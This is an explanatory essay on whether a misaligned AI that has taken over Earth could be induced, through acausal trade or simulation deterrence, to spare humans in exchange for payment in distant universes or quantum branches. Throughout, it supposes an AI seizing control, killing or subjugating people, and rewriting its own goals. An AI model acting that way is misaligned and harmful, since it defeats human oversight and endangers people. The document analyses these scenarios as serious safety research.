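# Whether a misaligned AI's goals could be satisfied by payment in distant universes

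## The proposed payment and what it asks of an AI's goals

Distant payment is a proposed way for humans to influence an artificial intelligence that they can neither reach nor talk to. The AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Suppose that it has taken control of the Earth and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in this literature of a goal with no value to humans. Suppose also that in another history, which split from this one before the takeover, humans solved alignment, meaning that they learned to build AI that reliably does what they want. They then settled a large part of the universe. These humans cannot rescue anyone in the first history, but they can turn some of their own planets into paperclips on the condition that the AI in the first history spares the humans under its power.

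In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes trading ten planets for one. The AI gives up the Earth, a tiny part of what it could control, and in return ten planets' worth of extra paperclips are made somewhere it will never see. The AI gains from this trade if it wants paperclips to exist anywhere, but if it wants them only in the region it controls, it loses a planet and gets nothing it values, even if the offer is raised to a million planets.

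### Light cones, branches and trade without contact

Nothing travels faster than light. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *Limits to Value*, take that limit as absolute and note that the reachable universe is finite under every cosmological possibility they consider, though cosmologists still debate whether the whole universe is finite. An agent's light cone is the region of space and time that its actions can affect or that can affect it. Because space is expanding, the part of the universe a civilization can still reach shrinks while it waits. Matolcsi cites philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

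A payer, the civilization that makes the distant payment, could be so far away that it lies outside the AI's light cone. The universe probably extends well beyond what anyone on Earth can see, perhaps without end. A large enough universe would contain other civilizations that reach the point of building powerful AI, including some that closely resemble ours.

The payer could also live in another quantum branch. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, one of several that physicists defend, the world keeps splitting into branches that no longer interact. Each branch has a weight, its quantum probability, and an AI that reasons about all the branches can use these weights to decide how much each should count. Whether the payer is in a far galaxy or another branch makes little difference to the AI's choice, because in both cases the AI will never observe the payment or receive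 any of it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to explain how trade could work without contact. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a player faces an exact copy of itself, the copy will reason the same way and reach the same decision, so the player can expect cooperation if it cooperates and defection if it defects. Many decision theorists conclude that the player should cooperate, even though no message or force passes between the two.

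Acausal trade extends this thought to an exchange of goods between parties that cannot affect or communicate with each other. Each acts on its prediction of the other or on its correlation with the other. In the paperclip case, the payer uses very capable AI of its own to work out what sorts of misaligned AI humans might have built and what each would do after winning. The misaligned AI works out what humans would do if they had won. If each party predicts that the other will keep its side of the deal if and only if it keeps its own, both can act as though they had signed a contract.

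A related proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is that agents across a large universe should benefit one another's values because their decisions are correlated. It does not require a particular partner. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality". In an example from Finnveden's *Implications of ECL*, someone who supports faction A in a struggle against faction B can either fight for influence or work on something that both factions want. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the mirror image of this choice and thinks about it in a similar way. If the supporter of A chooses the common good, that is evidence that the supporter of B will too. Faction A then loses a little influence on one planet and gains a little on the other, and both planets get the common good.

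ECL could lead a misaligned AI to treat its humans well. Finnveden imagines it giving humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. He adds that this would require some distant actors who care about us enough to value preserving civilizations that have not yet built advanced AI over other uses of the same resources. The AI must also care about what those actors do for it in return. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, suggested that many people are sceptical of the idea because they care little about distant events. A co-author agreed that the argument assumes concern for what happens outside the light cone and has less practical force for anyone who lacks it.

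### From deterrence to payment

The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 discussion list in 2007. On his blog, in posts including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson used the term "AI Deterrence Problem" for the task of persuading a rogue AI to let humans live when they have no power over it. His answer was to convince the AI that it might be inside a simulation run by a powerful friend of the humans, who would reward kindness and punish cruelty. He pointed out that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, with a human in place of the AI, and had concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational villain should let himself be deterred.

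Nelson thought the strategy would probably fail but that the stakes might justify trying it. His list of what could make an AI "deterrence-proof" consists mostly of flaws or quirks in reasoning, such as an axiom that the world is not a simulation. But the list also includes the possibility that the AI's final goals refer explicitly to things "outside any simulation". Even if such an AI reasoned perfectly, it would have no reason to care about what a simulator offers.

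Nelson's scheme was one-sided, since the humans made a threat and the AI yielded. Later commenters in the thread *How to deter a rogue AI* recast it as cooperation between the rogue AI and a friendly one, and presumably among many such AIs that all simulate each other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the simulation idea "anthropic capture" and treated it as a possible way to control an AI, which would try to please its simulators if it suspected it was in a simulation.

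The most detailed case against such hopes is Soares (2022), *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, was answering a belief he had met among people who know the newer decision theories, that agents who follow them will be friendly to one another. He argues that a paperclip maximizer cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only because it gets more paperclips that way. Somebody therefore has to pay it, and Soares doubts that anybody will pay enough. Friends of humanity elsewhere in the multiverse could create more flourishing civilizations by spending their resources where aligned AI is already in charge. They also have many other things to care about, and he sees no particular reason why they should put humans first. He allows that some aliens may own so much matter, and have so little use for the last of it, that they would build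 "great paperclip-piles" in return for a few spared species.

Soares also gives a short calculation against one version of the plan, in which humans ask the AI for half of the reachable universe and promise to pay it one per cent of the whole out of that half. The AI would end up with at most 51 per cent of the universe if it agreed, and all of it if it refused. Matolcsi accepts this reasoning and changes the terms. He asks for only one planet, and the payment comes from worlds in which humans solved alignment without any trade, rather than from what the AI hands over.

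Matolcsi's plan relies on simulations of young AIs, which he regards as equivalent to acausal trade but easier to think about. He would pay ten planets to an AI that leaves the humans alone, up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that both he and its inhabitants approve of, and two if the AI at least lets some human population live on in freedom. He admits that this is a bad bargain for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, because ten planets full of happy people are worth more than one. He would make the trade because he does not want his friends and their children to be killed. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares objected that the survivors might prefer to spend their planets on themselves. Matolcsi thinks that a small minority willing to pay out of its own share would be enough, and he says he intends to be part of it.

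### When the AI should accept

Suppose that the AI has won in its own branch and is choosing between sparing its humans and using everything. Sparing them costs it something there. In the payer's branch, sparing them makes it more likely that the payment exists. The AI gains on balance if

k × r × d × (value of the payment) > q × (value of what it gives up).

Here q is the weight of the AI's own branch and r is the weight of the payer's. The letter d measures how much the payment depends on the AI's choice. It is the probability that the payer pays if the AI spares its humans, minus the probability that the payer pays if the AI does not. The last factor, k, is how much the AI cares about things in the payer's branch compared with the same things in its own. An AI with k = 1 values paperclips in both branches equally, apart from the weights of the branches, while an AI with k = 0 does not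 care about the payer's branch at all.

Suppose q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, so that humans lose in 90% of the total weight and win in 10%. Suppose also that the payer is perfectly reliable (d = 1) and that the AI's values are linear, so twice as many planets are worth twice as much to it. The AI gives up one planet and the payer offers ten. If k = 1, the payment is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the sacrifice 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the AI accepts by a narrow margin. If k = 0.5, the payment is worth only 0.5 and the AI refuses. The payer would then have to offer more than 18 planets.

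| How much the AI cares about the payer's branch (k) | Worth of ten planets paid (against 0.9 given up) | Price of one spared planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | more than 9 planets |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | more than 18 planets |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | more than 90 planets |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | more than 900 planets |
| 0 | 0 | no price is enough |

Most rows of the table should encourage a payer. A civilization that has settled millions of galaxies could easily give up 900 planets, so an AI with only a faint concern for other branches may still be open to trade. In the last row, k is zero, so a payment in another branch has no value to the AI, however large it is. Much of the published argument concerns r, which Soares thinks may be so small that survivors could not buy even one star with all their matter, but no value of r would make this AI open to trade.

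Soares's essay is largely about the factor d, which is easy to overlook. He illustrates it with a variant of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In the original, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A only if it expects you to leave behind box B, which holds $1,000. Soares calculates that you should take box A alone if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. This follows from the same arithmetic as the acceptance condition. At that accuracy, the predictor fills box A with probability 0.5005 if you take one box and 0.4995 if you take both, so d = 0.001, and 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 you give up. In Soares's variant, another character fills both boxes whatever you do, so d = 0 and even an agent that would leave box B in the original puzzle takes both.

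A payer who gives ten planets to every paperclip maximizer out of kindness is in the same position as this second character, because the AI collects the payment and keeps the Earth as well. With the numbers above and k = 1, an offer of ten planets works only if d is greater than 0.9, which is a demanding standard for a promise about the far future. Several people who commented on Matolcsi's essay doubted that anyone alive today can bind their descendants to pay. One replied that a young AI would not know either way, would put the chance of payment at one half, and would still want the deal. But an offer of ten planets would then be worth only 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 to the AI, less than the 0.9 required, and the payer would again have to offer more than 18.

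The condition also helps to settle a dispute about whose goal the payer should serve. In the comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares argued that different losing branches will contain AIs with different goals, such as making paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and that the survivors cannot tell which AI killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answers that they need only pay the possible AIs in proportion to how often each would arise. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely goals and the payer divides its ten planets evenly among them. Each goal receives a tenth of a planet in the payer's branch, worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An AI with that goal wins in only a hundredth of the losing branches, which have a combined weight of 0.009, so its sacrifice of one planet counts for 0.009. The ratio of gain to sacrifice is the same as before. However, the payer must know roughly which goals are likely. If half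 of the ten planets go to goals that no winning AI ever has, each real goal receives only 0.005, which is less than the 0.009 sacrificed, and all the AIs refuse. Matolcsi expects that an advanced civilization could find the right proportions by simulating how such AIs come about, but Soares doubts it.

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay reaches nearly the same condition. The commenter thinks a well-designed paperclip maximizer should consider only its chance of winning and how many extra paperclips humans would pay if they won, not the number of simulated copies. This is right for a paperclip maximizer because its stipulated goal counts every paperclip in existence, which fixes k at 1, but k is an open question for any other AI.

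### Reach and scale

Finnveden calls a person's values "universe-wide" if a sufficiently large impact outside the light cone would dominate that person's choice between actions. He uses the term to describe whom his advice on ECL is for. His definition does not require distant events to dominate every actual decision.

The definition sets two requirements, and a goal can meet one without the other. The first is reach, which means the AI must care about things outside the light cone. The second is scale, which means its concern must keep growing as the distant effects grow, until it outweighs whatever is at stake nearby. Wanting as many paperclips as possible, anywhere, meets both requirements, but wanting as many as possible in the Milky Way meets only the second, so a payer in another galaxy or another branch has nothing to offer an AI with that goal.

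An AI's goals can also have reach without scale. Suppose an AI values distant paperclips, but all of them together can never be worth more to it than half a planet of its own. It values a first small payment as much as the pure maximizer would. With the weights used above, however, the most any payer could offer it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, against a sacrifice of 0.9. In the acceptance condition, k represents reach, while scale is reflected in the value of the payment, which may stop growing long before the number of planets does.

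Universe-wide values are enough for a trade in principle, provided that the payment depends on the AI's choice and the payer has enough resources, but they are not strictly necessary. If the capped AI just described valued the Earth at only a hundredth of a planet, its sacrifice would count for 0.009, and a payment worth 0.05 would win it over. How far an AI's concern for distant things must grow to make a trade possible depends on how much it values what it would give up.

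Finnveden thinks most people are more likely to have several sets of values, some of them universe-wide, than to have purely universe-wide values. His advice is about what the universe-wide sets should bargain for within the person. An AI's values might be divided in the same way. Payment could then appeal only to its universe-wide values, which would need enough influence over the AI's behavior to make it spare the humans.

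### Values and decision theory

Much of the writing on this subject is about whether an advanced AI would accept acausal reasoning. That depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose an action given its beliefs and goals. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what the action is evidence for, including the decisions of similar agents far away. Under the family of theories that Soares calls logical decision theory, it considers everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, such as an accurate prediction somebody has already made of its choice.

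These theories disagree about d. An AI that follows causal decision theory sets d at zero, because nothing it does now can cause a payment in another branch. It therefore turns down every offer, even if it wants paperclips everywhere in the universe. An AI that follows evidential or logical decision theory may set d well above zero. None of the three theories determines k. An AI could cooperate with its copies, make the choice that earns the million in Newcomb's problem and model the payer perfectly, and still refuse, because it wants paperclips on its own side of the horizon and the payer can only make them on the other. Finnveden distinguishes the two problems when he warns that AIs "might not have universe-wide values, and might not be ECL-sympathetic, by default", and either one is enough to prevent the trade.

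The distinction between them is less clear for agents that care only about the world that turns out to be real, and that stop regarding the payer's world as real once they know that the humans lost. Before learning the outcome, such an agent would have welcomed the bargain, because the payer's world might have been the actual one. Afterwards it has nothing to gain. Updateless decision theory, a member of the logical family, tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned where it stood, and so to honour the bargain anyway. Two commenters on Matolcsi's essay disagreed over whether that is reasonable. One said that he cares only about the real world and knows of no independent reason to act as though he cared about others. The other found it odd that an agent should want to constrain its later self, which has the same goals and knows more, and took this as a sign of a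 mistake somewhere in the first commenter's position. If the second commenter is right, an updateless AI could honour the bargain even though its goal covers only the actual world. An AI that wants paperclips only in the Milky Way has less reason to do so, even if it is updateless. The offer never looked good to it unless it was once unsure whether the payer's planets might lie in its own galaxy.

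It is also unclear which decision theory a victorious AI would follow. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that acausal theories maximize expected utility by their own standard, but that this does not imply that agents who use them acquire more resources or that any process selects for them. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason causally, as he believes many humans do, though another commenter replied that people's responses to threats suggest otherwise. Matolcsi wants to run real simulations instead of relying on prediction alone mainly because the AI might reason causally. A causal reasoner that suspects it is in a simulation can expect its good behaviour to cause the reward.

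## Goals confined to one place, one self, one branch or particular objects

A payer can buy off a paperclip maximizer because its goal covers every paperclip in existence. Most human goals are narrower. A mother wants her own children to do well, and a stranger raising other children in another galaxy does nothing to satisfy that goal. A misaligned AI may also have narrow goals, in which case k, the weight it gives to the payer's branch compared with its own, could be low or even zero.

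*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists five conditions that an agent must meet before it can gain from cooperation across a large universe. It must care to some extent about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or states of mind. It must care about what happens in regions where other cooperators may live. Those cooperators must be able to work out its values in enough detail, and must have the power to promote them. Cooperation must also leave everyone better off than if each had pursued its own goal alone.

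Oesterheld had ECL in mind, but a paid bargain requires the same conditions. k is above zero only if the AI cares about the world, including distant parts of it. An AI with k = 1 could still fail one of the other conditions. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one uses for the other's goal is lost to their own, so they can't both gain from a trade. Matolcsi's bargain avoids this problem because his payer would rather save the people on one planet than keep ten planets for itself.

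### Limits of space and time

A goal is local if it concerns only what happens within some region, period or branch. The simplest example, with k = 0, is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible within its own light cone.

A goal about a named region is harder to assess if the payer lives in another branch. If the two branches split ten years ago, both contain the Milky Way, with the same stars. An AI that cares only about the Milky Way in its own branch gets nothing from the payer. But its goal might cover the Milky Way in every branch, and then a payer who puts the ten planets there offers what the AI wants. The phrase "paperclips in the Milky Way" fits both goals, and an AI that has never had to choose between branches may not have settled on one.

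Concern can also fade gradually with distance. Oesterheld points out that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give only small sums to charity. They give mostly to local causes, although the same money would do more good in poorer countries. He infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near. In the terms used here, their k is low but not zero.

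Whether a payer can make up for fading concern depends on how fast it fades. Suppose an AI's concern halves with every billion light years and the weights are the same as before, so the price at k = 1 is just over nine planets. A payer 20 billion light years away would have to offer about 9.4 million planets, which a civilization with many galaxies could supply. At 100 billion light years, the price is about 10³¹ planets. Ord's figures, which Matolcsi cites, imply that about 15 billion galaxies are within our reach. Even with a hundred billion planets each, those galaxies would contain only about 1.5 × 10²¹ planets.

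A discount on the future works in the same way. Suppose the AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it must wait, and that it could have used the Earth at once. If the payer delivers after a thousand years, k is about 0.00004 and the price is about 208,000 planets. After ten thousand years the price is about 4 × 10⁴⁴ planets, which is more than any payer could provide. The payer should therefore build the paperclips as early as it can, but a young civilization has few planets to spare. The discount also increases the AI's loss from any delay in its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that if sparing the humans delays the expansion by a year, the AI loses at most one hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. An AI with this discount would lose 1 per cent of the value of everything it will ever make, which is a million times Matolcsi's figure.

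Distance may change what an agent wants as well as how much it cares. Oesterheld expects that many people who favour legal cannabis would feel uncomfortable if their own daughter began to smoke it regularly. He draws on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think concretely about near things and abstractly about remote ones. He concludes that cooperators across the universe should serve one another's "far values". An AI might want paperclips around it and something different in places it will never see, in which case ten distant planets of paperclips would be the wrong payment. But Oesterheld's reasons for expecting this split in other species are evolutionary, so they apply to an AI only if it learned the same habit of thought from humans.

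### Particular people and things

An object-bound goal is about particular things, and no copy elsewhere can take their place. Oesterheld uses an imaginary species, the Namuhs, to illustrate how such goals block cooperation. The Namuhs live in a distant part of the multiverse with slightly different laws of physics. They are more inclined than humans to think about acausal cooperation, but they care only about non-simulated Namuhs. Namuhs could not exist under our physics, so nobody here can do anything for them, however good their decision theory is.

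Oesterheld adds that real partiality is seldom so rigid. People who favour dogs over pigs usually care about pigs to some degree. Others say that only humans matter, but mean that only conscious beings matter and that only humans are conscious. Anyone who can create or protect conscious beings can give these people something they value. An AI's desire to control humans could also be flexible or rigid. If the AI wants to rule as many humans as possible, a distant payer could in principle supply them, though no decent payer would. But if it cares only about ruling the eight billion people it has conquered, k = 0.

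Matolcsi considers a similar case, in which an AI has goals about the humans in its own world that its simulators could not let it fulfil, because that would take away those people's freedom. The AI might also lose interest on learning that the humans around it were only actors. Matolcsi would then try to negotiate a substitute. If the AI loved hunting foxes, he might offer it thirty planets instead of ten, provided it hunted robot foxes with no feelings, which it would find less authentic but still enjoy. If thirty planets with robot foxes are worth as much to the AI as ten with real ones, it values a robot fox at a third of a real one, so a deal is still possible but takes more planets. An AI that cares only about real foxes would get nothing from any number of robots. Matolcsi accepts that no meaningful compromise may be possible with some AIs.

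When branches share a past, it is again unclear what counts as the same object. If the branches split late enough, the eight billion people under the AI's power also live in the payer's branch, or did until they died. An AI that regarded them as the same people would care somewhat about that branch, but the only payment it would want is power over the payer and the payer's own ancestors or friends.

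Some goals require only one example of a thing in the whole universe. Oesterheld describes a civilization of brilliant mathematicians who value new mathematical knowledge. Once any of them knows a theorem, another copy of the proof adds nothing. They care about the entire multiverse, so k = 1, but outsiders could help them only by proving something interesting that they would not have proved themselves. An AI with the same goal would gain nothing from being paid in theorems that were already known.

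The payer must also care about people outside its own branch, or it would have no reason to pay. Matolcsi wants to save his friends and their children, but in the branch where humans win, they survive. He admits that a million years later, with everyone safe, he might no longer think the bargain worth ten planets, which is why he wants to commit himself now. The bargain requires a payer who cares about the people in the losing branch almost as if they were his own friends. An AI whose goal is confined to particular objects does not care about their counterparts in this way.

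### Rules about the AI's own conduct

An AI might care more about how it acts than about what happens as a result. Suppose its only goal is never to tell a lie. The payer could fill ten planets with truthful machines, but none of their statements would be the AI's own, so k = 0. Oesterheld requires a cooperator to care about states of the world, which excludes such an AI, because the only reason to cooperate is the consequences of doing so.

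Oesterheld doubts that many people are like this. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 23.6 per cent called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and 44.1 per cent favoured an ethics of duty or of virtue. Yet 68.2 per cent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 7.6 per cent would not. Oesterheld adds that people often want others to keep the rules they keep themselves. Someone who would never kill, for example, usually wants fewer murders everywhere. An AI that similarly wanted fewer lies everywhere would gain something from ten planets of truthful machines.

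How much this helps the humans depends on the rules. An AI with a firm rule against killing spares them without any payment. If an AI instead has a rule that it must finish its assigned task, and the task uses up the Earth, a payer cannot buy an exemption. Payment can work only if the AI also cares about outcomes, and cares enough to override the rule.

### Concern for oneself

An indexical goal can only be stated with a word such as "I", "here", "now" or "actual". In "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se" (1979), the philosopher David Lewis explained why such goals are special by imagining two gods who share a world and know every fact that a complete description of it would contain. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and neither could find out by learning more facts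 about the world, because they already know them all.

Lewis concluded that what a person believes or desires can be a property he ascribes to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain, rather than a way for the world to be. A god who wants to be the one with the manna prefers one position to another in the same world. Such a preference is a problem for the payer, which can change what its own branch contains but cannot make anyone there be the AI in the other branch.

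Much then depends on whether the AI regards a copy of itself as itself. If it wants resources only for this running program, k = 0. If it regards any program with its memories and character as itself, the payer can run one and give it ten planets, and k may be as high as 1. People almost never have to decide this about themselves, but an AI might, because developers run many copies of a model at the same time.

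Stuart Armstrong's work on anthropic decision theory shows how much this choice can matter. The theory deals with agents who do not know which of several copies they are. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one copy of an agent will exist if it lands heads, two if it lands tails. The copies wake in identical rooms and do not know how the coin landed. Each can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies are identical, they all decide the same way.

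Suppose the ticket costs 60 cents. A selfless agent, which gives its winnings to some cause, adds up the results of all the purchases. After tails there are two purchases, each with a profit of 40 cents, and after heads there is one loss of 60 cents. The expected result is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = +10 cents, so the agent buys, as it would at any price below 67 cents. An agent that wants the largest total for its copies makes the same calculation and also buys. A selfish agent counts only one purchase in either case, for an expected result of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 cents, so it refuses. It would pay at most 50 cents, as would an agent that cares about the average outcome of its copies.

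The selfish agent's answer is disputable, because an egoist might reason that two of the three possible awakenings follow tails, put the chance of tails at two thirds, and pay up to 67 cents. Armstrong avoids assigning such probabilities and looks for the best decision directly. On his approach, agents with the same information and the same way of deciding can still make different choices when the price is 60 cents, because they count different things as their own gain.

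Each human apparently cares about himself more than about others. In *Where do selfish values come from*, Wei Dai calls this selfishness and thinks it needs an explanation, because a brain cannot contain a description of its owner at birth. He considers three designs for a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions. It could be created with a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

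An AI that values its own perceptions gains nothing from distant planets it will never perceive. If an AI's goal contains a fixed description, k depends on whether anything in the payer's branch fits that description. An AI that cares about less with each observation starts with k = 1, but k drops to 0 once it observes something that distinguishes its branch from the payer's, such as its own victory.

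### Concern for the actual world only

Lewis held that "actual" is indexical too. The inhabitants of any possible world can correctly call their own world "actual", just as people anywhere can call their location "here". An AI that wants paperclips only in the actual world therefore has an indexical goal, although it may be entirely unselfish.

Unlike an AI that cares only about its own branch, such an AI regards the payer's branch as part of the actual world if it believes the many-worlds interpretation. In that case, k = 1. A payer in a distant galaxy of the same universe is equally real. The payer is nonexistent only if history takes a single course and the humans lost. An AI that gives many-worlds an even chance would multiply the value of the payment by one half. Its own sacrifice would count for 0.9 if there are many branches and 1 if there is only one, or 0.95 on average. The payer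 would then have to offer more than 19 planets for the Earth, about twice the usual number. If the AI gives many-worlds only a 10 per cent chance, the payer would have to offer more than 99.

Suppose this AI is certain that only one history is real, but does not yet know who will win. It then has a 0.9 chance of giving up one planet and a 0.1 chance of gaining ten, for an average gain of 0.1 planets. Once it knows it has won, it can only lose a planet. The two commenters on Matolcsi's essay disagreed about this change of outlook.

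Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is the one who cares only about the real world. He had been questioning Dai, who said that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory but still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew. DiGiovanni saw no good reason for the norm that one's choices must fit together over time. Without that norm, he thought, acting as if he cared about nonexistent worlds would mean pretending to have preferences he didn't have.

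The other commenter was puzzled that anyone would want to overrule a better-informed later self, but thought the conflict would make sense if all possible worlds existed and your concern kept shrinking to those you might still be in. Your earlier and later selves would then have different values. But the commenter found it odd for an altruist to stop caring about others as the evidence came in. DiGiovanni has said elsewhere that he is "pretty unconvinced" by the mathematical universe hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists, though he sees its initial appeal as an explanation of why our universe has its laws.

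DiGiovanni's answer to the puzzle relies on a well-known example. A traveller is dying in a desert, and a driver who can predict his behaviour will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. In the desert, the traveller wants to be someone who pays. At the cash machine in town, he is already safe, and paying only costs him money. In DiGiovanni's view, the two selves face different incentives because they know different things, not because they disagree about values.

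DiGiovanni develops this in *Against dynamic consistency*, which draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, you today and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers who share most of their values, and each should do what is best from where it stands. If their choices together lead to a sure loss, neither has been irrational, just as two people can each act sensibly and still do badly together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had pointed out that the traveller, while still in the desert, would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay. Carlsmith asked why the traveller should not skip the bomb and pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the traveller's mother, who values his life as much as he does, meets them in town, and the driver demands that she burn five dollars. She has no reason to do it, because her son is already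 safe.

DiGiovanni thinks an earlier self should bind a later one if it really can, but he denies that merely intending to pay is enough. An AI that can rewrite its own code may be much better at binding itself than a human is. But to honour a bargain with a payer it no longer believes is real, it would have to bind itself before it learned who had won. At that stage, it might not have had the ability to do so, or any reason to think about distant payers.

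In some cases the AI may have no suitable earlier self. Matolcsi argues that the payer's civilization need not have split from ours recently, and that humanity's chances as they stood 200 years ago may be the relevant ones. If the histories diverged that early, the AI may never have existed at a time when both were still possible. DiGiovanni complains that people use updateless reasoning even where no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind the later one. A defender of updateless decision theory would say that the AI should give up the planet even then, but an AI that shares DiGiovanni's view would keep it.

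The table gives the value of k for each of these goals when the payer lives in another branch.

| What the AI wants | k | What k depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips within its own light cone | 0 | The payer is out of reach by definition |
| Paperclips in the Milky Way | 0 or 1 | Whether the goal covers that galaxy in other branches |
| Paperclips, with a discount on the future | Between 0 and 1 | How soon the payer delivers |
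| Control over these particular humans | 0, or more if it accepts substitutes | What the AI regards as the same people |
| To keep a rule itself | 0, or more if it wants others to keep the rule | How much it cares about others' conduct |
| Resources for itself | 0 without copies, up to 1 with them | Whether it regards a copy as itself |
| Paperclips in the actual world | 0 if history takes one course, 1 if every branch is real | The AI's beliefs about physics |

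### Would a reflective AI drop its indexical goals?

An AI that can examine and rewrite its own goals might not keep an indexical one for long. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among the field's open problems. He writes that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would want to change them. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, although humans seem to have them.

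The pressure to change goals is clearest when an AI is about to copy itself. Suppose one copy will go to a rich star system and the other to a poor one, and the rich copy could give up one planet so that the poor copy gains ten. If the copies are selfish, the rich one will refuse once it knows where it is. The poor copy has nothing to offer in return, so even a correlation between their decisions does not help. But before the copying, the AI has an equal chance of becoming either copy, so its expected net gain from the gift is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets. It therefore has a reason to rewrite its goal in advance so that each copy counts the other's planets as its own.

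Dai generalized this argument in the comments on DiGiovanni's essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He argued that an agent that expects its future self to act against its present preferences should, if it can, become updateless and give up its indexical values. Most agents at most times would then either descend from agents that had made this change or have been updateless from the start. If he is right, a payer would encounter few advanced AIs with purely indexical goals.

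These AIs would not necessarily care about the payer's branch. An AI that rewrites its goals does so to serve the preferences it has at that moment. In the example, it has a reason to make its future copies care about each other, but no reason to start caring about beings it doesn't already care about. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about belief. An agent that becomes updateless today should do so based on what it knows today, and it can keep everything it has already learned. Dai has called the corresponding move for goals "freezing" one's selfish values.

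A commenter on Dai's earlier post described what a frozen goal could look like. An agent could care about the welfare of one particular individual, including that individual's versions in other possible worlds, and be perfectly consistent on reflection. An AI can therefore replace the word "I" in its goal with a description of itself, which turns an indexical goal into an object-bound one. If the AI did this before its branch split from the payer's, the description may fit its descendants in both branches, and the payer could offer something to those in its own branch. If it did so after the split, it could write the description so that nothing in the payer's branch would fit, and k would stay at zero permanently.

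Dai's reply would move k in the other direction. He imagines resolving today that he will eventually become updateless from today's standpoint. When the time comes, he notices that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. He could treat the omission as a historical accident and act as though he had made the resolution then, and he could go back still further in the same way. An AI that rewound its values like this might reach a standpoint from which the payer's branch mattered as much as its own. DiGiovanni answers that a hypothetical predecessor's preferences are not his, and that ignoring them is no mistake by his own standards. Another commenter objects to any kind of lock-in and asks whether Dai would want his ten-year-old self to have had that power over him.

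Dai does not claim to know whether people should freeze their values, return to earlier ones or let them keep changing. He thinks this is hard to answer because humans are guided by ideas and philosophy and have no well-defined goal. If a victorious AI is like humans in this respect, its concern for other branches could depend on which philosophical arguments it later finds convincing.

None of this gives an AI a reason to change goals that are local or tied to particular objects but not indexical. An AI that wants paperclips only in its own Milky Way, under a fixed description that picks out only that galaxy, wants the same thing before and after every observation, and so do its copies. Updateless decision theory is compatible with such a goal, since it allows an agent to value some places, people or copies above others as long as the valuation never changes. A constant discount of 1 per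 cent a year is also stable, because the AI's ranking of two future dates stays the same as they approach. The AI would want to restrict its own later choices only if its discount were steep for the coming year and shallower for later ones.

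## How the value of a payment depends on its size

An AI that cares about the payer's branch as much as its own (k = 1) may still turn down every offer. Its answer depends on how much more it values a large payment than a small one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to make such comparisons exact. It defines one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. By a similar test, an AI has linear value if it is indifferent between ten planets for certain and a 50% chance of twenty, with none otherwise. If it prefers the certain ten, it has diminishing returns.

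As before, suppose the AI's branch has a weight of 0.9, the payer's branch has a weight of 0.1, and the payer is perfectly reliable. The AI would give up one planet, the Earth.

### Linear value

If an AI's value is linear, it gains 0.1x from x planets in the payer's branch and loses 0.9 by giving up the Earth, so it accepts any offer of more than nine planets. In general, its price for each planet it gives up is q/r planets in the payer's branch. This price is finite unless the payer's branch has no weight, so in every other case some payment is large enough.

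The payer may not own that many planets. Soares doubted that the survivors could buy even one star, based on a rough calculation that Matolcsi quotes. Soares supposed that humans were 75 quantum coincidences away from winning, each with even odds, and that the AI's value was linear in matter. The payer's weight is then 1/2⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, so the payer would have to give about 3.8 × 10²² planets for the Earth. The galaxies within reach would hold only about 1.5 × 10²¹ planets, roughly 1/25 of that number.

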